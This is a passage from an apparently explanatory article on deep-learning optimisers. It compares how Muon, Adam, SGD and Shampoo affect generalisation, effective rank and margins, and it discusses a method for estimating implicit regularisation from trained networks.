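This result depended heavily on the set-up, which was a transformer with only attention layers, trained with squared-error loss. With the cross-entropy loss, layer normalisation or the usual feed-forward layers, SGD also failed on the missing step. Adam and AdamW failed even in the original set-up. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer Adam to Muon for language models, which use all three of these components.

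One control experiment supports the explanation, however. Dragutinović and colleagues used AdamW to train only part of the first attention head at first, then gradually let the other weights train too. The network then learned the missing step better, although success varied greatly with the step size. Changing the order in which the network saw the sequences did not help when training with Muon.

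### Evidence for more robust features

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, reached a more favourable conclusion about Muon with larger networks. They trained a residual network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT-S) on ImageNet, and two GPT-2-type language models on web text. They gave each optimiser the same training budget and tuned its step size separately. They tested the models on corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or text with typing errors, and on new tasks after further training.

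| Model and test | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted images | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on corrupted images | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-18, accuracy on car models | 52.5% | 49.2% | 53.0% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on car models | 40.4% | 44.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-2, perplexity on text with typing errors | – | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2, perplexity after instruction tuning (Alpaca) | – | 16.3 | 15.1 |

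For the car models, Ruan and colleagues retrained only the output layer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. GPT-2 has no SGD results because SGD does not train such models effectively. The values are averages over three runs. The Alpaca averages differ by little more than the variation between runs, and Muon's lead over SGD on ResNet-18 is small.

The figures also update the 2017 comparison of Adam with SGD by showing that which optimiser generalises better depends on the architecture. SGD was better for the convolutional network, but Adam was better for the vision transformer on both tests in the table.

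Hidden layers trained with Muon had a higher average effective rank than those trained with Adam, 16.0 against 11.1 in GPT-2 and 6.9 against 1.9 in ViT-S. Ruan and colleagues explain this with a linear model in which classes form groups, as breeds of dog do, and some features are shared by a group while others belong to one class. With 100 classes per group and features of equal strength, Adam makes the separation between groups 101 times as strong as the separation within them. For Muon the ratio is about 10, so Muon distinguishes classes within a group better at the same training loss. They prove that this gives Muon a larger average margin than Adam, and a larger one than gradient descent until the loss becomes extremely small.

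The theorem compares optimisers at equal loss, but the experiments compare them at equal training budgets. Muon trains faster, so part of its advantage on corrupted inputs may come from being further along in training. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing runs at the same training loss. It varies the power p to which Adam raises its average squared gradient before dividing by it. The usual value is ½, and p = 0 gives gradient descent with momentum. If two weights have typical gradients of 1 and 0.01, their steps differ by a factor of 100 at p = 0 and 10 at p = ¼, and are equal at p = ½.

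Once the runs had equal loss, the effect of the learning rate largely disappeared, but p still affected how updates were distributed within the network. For a residual network on CIFAR-100, p also changed which images were hardest to fit. A larger p lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the worst-fitted ones. Adaptive scaling therefore changes more than training speed, although a different distribution of updates does not by itself imply better or worse generalisation.

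### Do the two Muon studies conflict?

Both studies found that Muon learns many directions at similar rates and produces a higher effective rank than the optimiser they compared it with. They disagree mainly about whether this is desirable, because they used different tests. In the routing task, a rank of 4 is enough, and additional directions make it easier to memorise each combination separately. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and features that are useless for one task may help with another.

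The comparisons also differ. Dragutinović and colleagues mainly compared Muon with SGD, and their tests required correct answers on new combinations without further training. Ruan and colleagues compared Muon with Adam in their language experiments, and their transfer tests allowed retraining. On ResNet-18, where results for both SGD and Muon were available, the two performed nearly equally. Neither study supports a general ranking of the optimisers.

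Effective rank is not a reliable sign of quality. Pascanu and colleagues credited Shampoo's resistance to forgetting to a lower effective rank, while Ruan and colleagues, studying Muon, associated better transfer with a higher one. Yet Shampoo and Muon are closely related. For a gradient matrix G, a Shampoo step that ignores past gradients is (GGᵀ)^(−1/4)·G·(GᵀG)^(−1/4), which sets every non-zero singular value to 1, as Muon's ideal step does. The same kind of update can apparently raise or lower the effective rank, depending on the network and the task.

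### Estimating implicit regularisation from a trained network

For most practical networks, nobody can derive the penalty that corresponds to a training procedure. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, propose to estimate it. Suppose the trained weights minimise the training loss L plus some unknown penalty R. At such a minimum the two gradients cancel:

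−∇L = ∇R

One chooses a family of penalties, computes both gradients at the trained weights, and finds the penalty in that family that comes closest to satisfying this equation.

Early stopping can act like a penalty on the weights, as when gradient descent fits w1 + 2·w2 = 5. After one step of size 0.1 from zero, the weights are (0.5, 1) and −∇L is (2.5, 5). The penalty ½λ(w1² + w2²) has gradient λ·(0.5, 1) at that point, which equals −∇L when λ = 5, so minimising the loss with this penalty gives the same weights. After the second step, the weights are (0.75, 1.5) and the matching λ is 1.67. The implied penalty shrinks towards zero as training continues.

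Rudoler and colleagues first checked the method on cases with known answers. It recovered l_1 and l_2 penalties of moderate strength from deep ReLU networks. It also recovered the penalty that theory predicts for early stopping in linear regression with ten weights. That penalty has 55 unknown coefficients, and one training run gives only ten equations, so they combined runs on ten datasets.

Another check concerned step size. Theory predicts that gradient descent with step size η closely follows gradient flow on a modified loss, L + (η/4)·‖∇L‖², where the added term penalises large gradients. For L = ½w² and η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.9. Gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by 0.9048 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the modified one. The estimated strength of the penalty agreed with the prediction.

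Dropout was harder to describe. Theory for linear models relates dropout to an l_2 penalty, so Rudoler and colleagues fitted an l_2 penalty to MNIST networks trained with different amounts of dropout. In narrow networks, the estimated penalty rose sharply at high dropout rates. But the penalty explained only a small part of the loss gradient, and networks retrained with it instead of dropout did not reach the same test performance.

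The method can measure what keeps training away from a minimum of the loss, but it cannot directly show why training selects one minimum over another, which limits its use for testing the 2014 hypothesis. At an interpolating solution the loss gradient is zero, so the estimated penalty is zero too, both at (1, 2) and at (0, 2.5), although different optimisers reach these solutions. A second version measures deviations from the gradient during training, but plain gradient descent has none unless it is compared with gradient flow.

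### Language models trained in about one pass

The 2014 argument concerns networks that fit all their training examples, but language models usually see most of their training text only about once. If every batch is new, its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, and its loss, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the test loss. Training and test performance then barely differ. If one optimiser reaches a lower loss than another on the same text, the simplest explanation is that it optimises better.

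The margin theorems do not apply directly to language models either, because they assume that the model classifies every training example correctly. Several words could often plausibly come next in a text, so no model can rank the actual one first every time. Ruan and colleagues point out that a well-trained GPT model can have negative average margins even on clean text. The margin averaged over the layers of their larger model, with 354 million weights, was about −3 with either optimiser.

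The optimiser can still affect what a model does outside its training distribution, since two models with the same loss on ordinary text may respond differently to unusual inputs or further training. The GPT-2 results in the table are consistent with such an effect but do not isolate it, because the models had equal budgets rather than equal losses.

Fine-tuning is closer to the original setting because it often makes several passes over a small dataset. Dragutinović and colleagues cite concurrent work in which GPT-2 models pretrained and fine-tuned with Muon memorised more than those trained with Adam or SGD. The evidence is still limited in scale. Muon is already used to train large models such as DeepSeek-V4, whereas Ruan and colleagues compared optimisers on models with 354 million weights, using a single run for each optimiser.
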